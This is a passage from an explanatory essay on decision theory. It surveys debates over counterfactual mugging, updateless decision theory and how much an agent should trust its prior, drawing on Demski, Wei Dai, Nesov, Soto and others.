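The principle of guaranteed payoffs also rules out some attractive bets. Suppose a good predictor offers you two dollars to one on a fair coin. If you lose, you can back out without penalty, but the predictor pays your winnings only if it predicts that you would have paid your losses. If you would pay your losses, the bet is worth 50 cents on average for each dollar you stake. If you follow the principle, you back out whenever you lose, so the predictor will never pay you. MacAskill could accept this and add that you would be better off as the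 kind of person who pays.

He does distinguish the act of paying from the disposition to pay. Under what he calls global CDT, one uses causal expected utility to evaluate acts, dispositions, rules and anything else that can be better or worse. Refusing Omega can then be the right act even if being a payer is the right disposition, and someone with the right disposition will sometimes act irrationally. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that this fails if the coin is deterministic. Once you know that it landed tails, heads was never really possible, so an updateful evaluation of dispositions also leaves heads out. The disposition to pay this request is then worth −$100, like the act. It is the right disposition only if you evaluate it from before you learned about the coin, as updateless theorists recommend doing for acts.

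Demski rejects the division between acts and policies in a 2026 essay. He argues that a decision problem consists of more than an agent's beliefs and options. It should also specify how the agent comes to face the choice, so that we can compare how different decision procedures perform in it. The agent's beliefs should match the true probabilities, conditional on what it observes. If we then judge procedures by their average results across the whole problem, paying Omega is the better choice.

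Demski also considers a stricter requirement that favours updateful theories. It forbids Omega from imagining an agent that is wrongly certain of what it sees, so anyone asked for $100 must give proper weight to the chance that they exist only in Omega's prediction. This gives an updateful agent the information it needs to pay, much as in the simulation argument. He finds something meaningful in both requirements.

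Demski suggests that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set them against one another. One way to make this precise is to reject a policy if another would be better for some of the agent's possible selves and worse for none. This test rules out refusing on both sides of the symmetric game, because paying on both sides gives each self $9,900. It allows refusing in Nesov's version, because paying would cost the self on tails $100. By the end of the essay, Demski accepts that an agent may refuse Omega because it wants good results in the real world and not in some other one, though he says he hasn't fully worked out this picture.

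### Caring about your own branch

Wei Dai traces much of the disagreement to how UDT represents an agent's preferences. Its utility function ranks possible histories of the world, and nothing in those histories marks which person is "me". If someone copies a UDT agent, both copies care equally about what happens to the first, so UDT can't accommodate indexical values such as special concern for one's own branch. Humans plausibly have such values, and Dai thinks this may explain why UDT's advice about the bomb seems bizarre to many people.

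In the discussion under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a reader pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit, before looking into the boxes, to taking Left. The apparent disagreement with UDT would come from failing to make a useful commitment. Dai replied that someone who was selfish in this way and had made no commitment could still rationally take Right. He didn't know how to answer such a person without showing that their values were wrong, and the reader agreed. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can use the same defence.

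Concern for other branches can also come in degrees. Suppose you value a dollar on heads at λ times a dollar on tails, where λ is between 0 and 1. The two sides were equally likely, so you should pay if λ × $10,000 exceeds $100, which only requires λ to be above 1%. If Omega's prize were $101, λ would have to be above 99%. A fully updateless agent pays in both cases, but someone who cares moderately about their counterfactual self would pay for the large prize and refuse for the small one. Most people's willingness to pay in Nesov's version is therefore weak evidence that they are updateless.

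Asking which choice "wins" won't tell you how large λ should be. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that none of four possible meanings of "winning" does much to determine how an agent should decide. The first is avoiding strategies that are certain to leave you worse off than an alternative. This counts against refusing in the symmetric game, but in Nesov's version neither paying nor refusing is certain to do worse. The second is doing well in the long run, which can't help with an offer that comes only once.

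The third is a good track record, but past success is a guide only if the same causes are at work in the new case, and judging whether they are takes further assumptions. The last is agreement with our intuitions about which choices are correct. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't regard this as a measure of performance, and intuitions about Omega conflict with one another anyway.

They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance. One candidate, time-slice rationality, would undermine the precommitment argument altogether. On this view, which they take from the philosopher Brian Hedden, you before the toss and you after it are different decision-makers. The earlier one may bind the later one if it can, but if it hasn't, the person Omega asks has no obligation to carry out a plan that would have been best for someone who didn't yet know how the coin would land.

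## Does the answer survive when the prior is in doubt?

Even if you accept the updateless rule, you need a prior to apply it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, asks where readers who would pay Omega got the 0.5s in their calculation. The puzzle supplies them by stipulating a fair coin, and it mentions no other predictor. A real agent's prior would include many other possibilities, some of which could reverse the answer.

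### A predictor who rewards refusers

One comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega but never asks you for anything. No-mega predicts what you would have done if you had never met it and Omega had asked you for $100. If you would have refused, it gives you $10,000.

Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p, and otherwise Omega with its coin. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if

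4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p,

which means p must be below 99/299, or about 0.33. Another reader did the same calculation with stakes of 1 and 10 and got 9/29.

Yudkowsky replied that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. He would therefore get the $10,000 only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about it, but in the comment No-mega predicts what he would do without that knowledge. However, a UDT agent whose prior includes No-mega does know about it and has to take it into account when choosing a policy.

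Other readers answered that once Omega has appeared, you can be almost sure that you are dealing with Omega. The objector pointed out that an updateless agent isn't supposed to reason that way. If you judge from before you knew which predictor you would meet, you have to take No-mega into account. But if you use everything you know now, you also know that the coin landed tails, so paying only loses money. To get the usual answer, that you should pay, you have to update on meeting Omega but not on the coin.

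One way to defend paying is to add a third predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. If you are as likely to meet this predictor as No-mega, their rewards cancel and paying again has the higher expected value. This defence depends on assuming that the prior is symmetrical.

### Which facts should an agent ignore?

Nesov made the choice of prior harder in September 2009 by replacing the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. In this version, now known as counterlogical mugging, Omega tells you that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid if it were even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should think odd and even equally likely, so before Omega reveals the digit, being willing to pay has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with the coin.

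With both the coin and the digit, you are uncertain beforehand and have to plan for both answers. Nesov considers it a false intuition that the cases differ because the coin could have landed either way, whereas the digit could never have been odd. Uncertainty about a fact that computation alone could settle, such as the digit, is called logical uncertainty.

Omega now needs a way to work out what you would do if the digit were different. Nesov has Omega alter your program so that it gets "even" wherever it would have calculated that the digit is odd. A reader asked how this would work if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, since it is unclear what anyone would do if 0 were odd. According to a further comment, the answer depends on the details of Omega's program. The problem is better defined if Omega predicts what you would do when told that the digit is even, because it can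 run your program with that input.

Even then, it is hard to say when an agent should stop paying. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 post, considers an AI that can't calculate the digit but can write a program that can. The program will face Omega in the AI's place, and the AI has to decide now whether the program should pay. The decision is equivalent to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI writes a program that pays. A reflectively consistent agent would then seem to need a fixed prior about mathematics, and would keep paying even if the answer were as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

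*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the same conflict using two agents. A "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit should pay, and a "smart" agent that can compute it should refuse. Yet if the stupid agent could build a smart one, it would build one that pays.

Demski thinks paying is right in general, but refusing seems sensible to him if Omega uses the first digit of pi. To find a prior that favours paying, you would have to go back to before you knew that pi begins with 3. He accepts that how much knowledge to include in the prior is subjective, even for a UDT agent.

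Ordinary facts can be just as familiar. Benja Fallenstein imagines that Omega's toss happened a million years ago, and that on heads Omega would have made the sky green. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to commit to paying. Fallenstein argued in 2010 that you should therefore refuse, but later decided that you should pay. If the sky had been green, the version of you who grew up under a blue one would have been merely possible, but Omega's guess about that person's choice would still have affected what really happened. That person would reason exactly as you do, including the step "I am conscious, so I must exist", so Fallenstein concluded that you shouldn't update even on your own existence.

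I find this hard to accept. No human has ever held the prior under which paying is the best choice, so the argument that you would have agreed to pay beforehand doesn't support that prior.

A more systematic approach is to ignore whatever Omega ignores. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value equally likely. Omega lets you watch some demonstration tosses before the one that counts. If it predicts what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, a UDT agent uses them to estimate the bias. With Nesov's stakes, the agent would expect to break even by paying after 99 tails in a row, when the chance of heads on the next toss is 1/101, and would refuse to pay after 100.

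Omega could instead set the chance of a reward on heads equal to your chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstrations you might have seen. A UDT agent then pays even after 100 tails, because being willing to pay in that case makes the reward more likely after every other demonstration too.

This approach works if you know how Omega makes its predictions, but it is hard to extend to mathematics. Demski and colleagues model mathematical reasoning with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements and improves them as it computes. They call such an agent's prior "terrible" because its early beliefs can be almost anything. It is also unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by calculating.

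Demski had proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, uses those early beliefs to choose a policy, and lets the policy draw on the better beliefs that come later. The agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard to calculate in the early stage. With a shorter early stage, it pays on easier digits too, but it chooses its policy using worse beliefs.

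Demski calls this "a dirty hack" and gives no rule for how long the early stage should last. A later comment argues that no general rule is possible, because to know which information to avoid, you must either have already thought about it, and so updated on it, or have been lucky in your prior.

### Paying for the same toss forever

Demski brought these worries together in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), which opens with a repeated version of the mugging. After the coin lands tails, you pay Omega $100, but it returns every week, forever, to ask again about the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week for which it predicted you would pay on tails.

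After 100 weeks, someone who always pays has lost $10,000. Judged from before the toss, however, 100 weeks of paying are worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000.

If Omega tossed a new coin each week, a payer could expect to come out ahead by about that much. Here the same toss, which landed tails, applies every week, so the payer never receives anything. A UDT agent still pays each time, because the choice between always paying and always refusing has the same structure as the original one. Demski expects that many people who would pay the first time will feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

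Several readers did not share this feeling. One compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. You also learn nothing relevant after the first week, since Omega is honest and you already know the coin landed tails. Demski conceded in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the example persuades only people who already have the intuition.

His second example is stronger. Suppose your prior gives a 50% chance that you will end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and will reward you greatly if your policy is the one an updateful theory would recommend if they offered no reward. If Omega's game is certain to take place on Earth, paying there adds 0.5 × $4,950 to the value of your policy, while refusing adds half of whatever the lizards offer. A UDT agent therefore refuses Omega if the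 lizards' reward is above $4,950. It refuses even after finding itself on Earth, because it never updates on that.

With a one-in-a-million chance of Lizard World, a reward of about $5 billion would have the same effect. This is No-mega's challenge again, now as a problem about learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some weight to every computable world, including very strange ones. An agent that updates can dismiss most of them as evidence comes in, but a UDT agent may go on obeying their inhabitants.

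One reader replied that updating agents have a similar problem, since they might believe in a god who will reward them after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed, but thought the problem was significantly worse for UDT. Another reader suggested that as many worlds would reward a given act as would punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger, but doubted that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out. Unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, he expects that imaginary worlds will often influence a UDT agent more than its knowledge of its own world does.

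### Updating late

The claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging usually assumes that the agent's prior matches the description of the problem. Demski points out that a real agent would have to learn that it faces this problem, and that its prior must contain nothing else important enough to change its choice. He proposes two conditions that would make such learning possible. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what it would become if the agent updated on each new piece of information.

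- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier stage, and that stage advances without limit as t increases.

Learning-UDT still includes P₀, so the agent must eventually act as its original prior recommends. It can satisfy the condition only if P₀, P₁ and all later priors eventually recommend the same actions. Under Eventual Learning, the agent can instead stop following its original prior.

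Suppose an agent always uses its beliefs from 52 weeks earlier. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, those beliefs can include a good understanding of Omega but not the result of the latest toss, so the agent pays. If Omega asks about the same toss every week, the agent pays for 52 weeks, loses $5,200, and then stops.

Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and the condition doesn't settle how long the delay should be. One of the originators of "open-minded" updatelessness explains under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the term originally had a slightly different meaning, in which an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how priors ought to be set.

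Another idea is to treat the prior as the result of bargaining between hypotheses, each representing the interests of its own branch. Demski credits this to Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor. In a toy example, you have $500, Omega asks five times about the same toss, and you choose the number of payments that maximises the product of your final wealth on heads and your final wealth on tails.

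| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice, whereas a UDT agent that values each dollar equally would pay all five times. Demski suspects that Lizard World is asking for too much, and bargaining might also limit its influence. But the example assumes that both branches get nothing if they fail to agree. In Nesov's problem, the self that sees tails can keep its money, so it has no reason to accept a deal. Demski acknowledges this and imagines the mugging as part of some larger bargain.

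### Can an agent distrust its own prior?

Demski has an imaginary critic argue for orthodox UDT. The critic says that a UDT agent departs from what looks best in its own branch only when it has a good reason. An agent that eventually updates ignores that reason, the critic argues, so its earlier self would want to make it updateless. One could instead choose a prior that rules out strong connections between branches, but the critic calls this delusional unless reality rules them out too.

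Demski replied that nobody had yet proved that UDT agents would keep their own design. He and his colleagues have since proved this under strong assumptions, as described earlier. But those proofs evaluate self-modification by the agent's prior, whose reliability is in dispute here, so they give a good reason to keep the design only if the prior is good. Demski accepts that updatelessness is best "if you trust the prior".

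The critic says that an agent must trust its own prior. Demski responds by supposing that we know exactly what humans value and are building a UDT machine to pursue it. The critic says we should give the machine our own prior, but we don't know precisely what that is. We would want the machine to learn which of several candidate priors is correct, and to update on what it learned. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to use.

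cousin_it doubted that this requires any departure from UDT, and the reply used an example about values. Suppose a machine thinks it equally likely that it should value rainbows or puppies. A universe full of the right thing is worth 100 if that is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies. A UDT machine that can find out which is right does best by making whatever the evidence favours, which scores 95 on average, against 50 for always making rainbows.

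But suppose each hypothesis values what happens in the universe where the other is true as much as what happens in its own. Always making rainbows then scores 0.5 × 200 = 100, while following the evidence still scores 95, so the machine makes rainbows whatever it learns. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Someone who fully accepts UDT could say that this is another counterfactual mugging and that the machine is right to make rainbows regardless.

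Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, argues that the trade-off between learning and keeping commitments is unavoidable. An agent can't escape it by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned.

Soto's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to be aggressive or back down, and both do worst if neither backs down. An updateless player may commit to aggression early because it vaguely believes that others usually back down. It may then refuse to learn more, in case the knowledge makes the player easier to exploit. If both players do this, they end up in the conflict they most wanted to avoid. An agent with a poor prior loses $100 in Nesov's problem, but the harm could be far greater in Chicken.

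Cole Wyeth sees the problem as a conflict between consistency and learning. Bayesians can usually tolerate a bad prior because evidence corrects it. An updateless agent gives up this protection, and if it is also updateless about mathematics, one early mistake in arithmetic could mislead it forever. Wyeth suggests using EDT to choose policies based on everything the agent currently knows. Such an agent would commit to paying in muggings it expects to face, without having to honour commitments that only a more ignorant self would have made. The danger returns if the agent can rewrite itself as soon as it is switched on, when it knows almost nothing.

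A mathematical theory of learning might show how to combine the two aims. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world. Vanessa Kosoy said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that it "basically solves" counterfactual mugging and the other problems that motivated UDT. Soto also mentions unpublished results by Kosoy's collaborator Diffractor, in which updateless policies eventually do well if there isn't too much information that would be harmful to learn.

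Neither proves that an agent can learn to pay Omega. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that no agent can stick perfectly to its prior and also learn. The commenter recommends sticking to the prior about physics but learning about logic, which would mean paying when Omega tosses a coin but refusing once you have calculated the digit of pi. The commenter believes that a formal version of this rule implies something like Eventual Learning, but calls the proof "future work".
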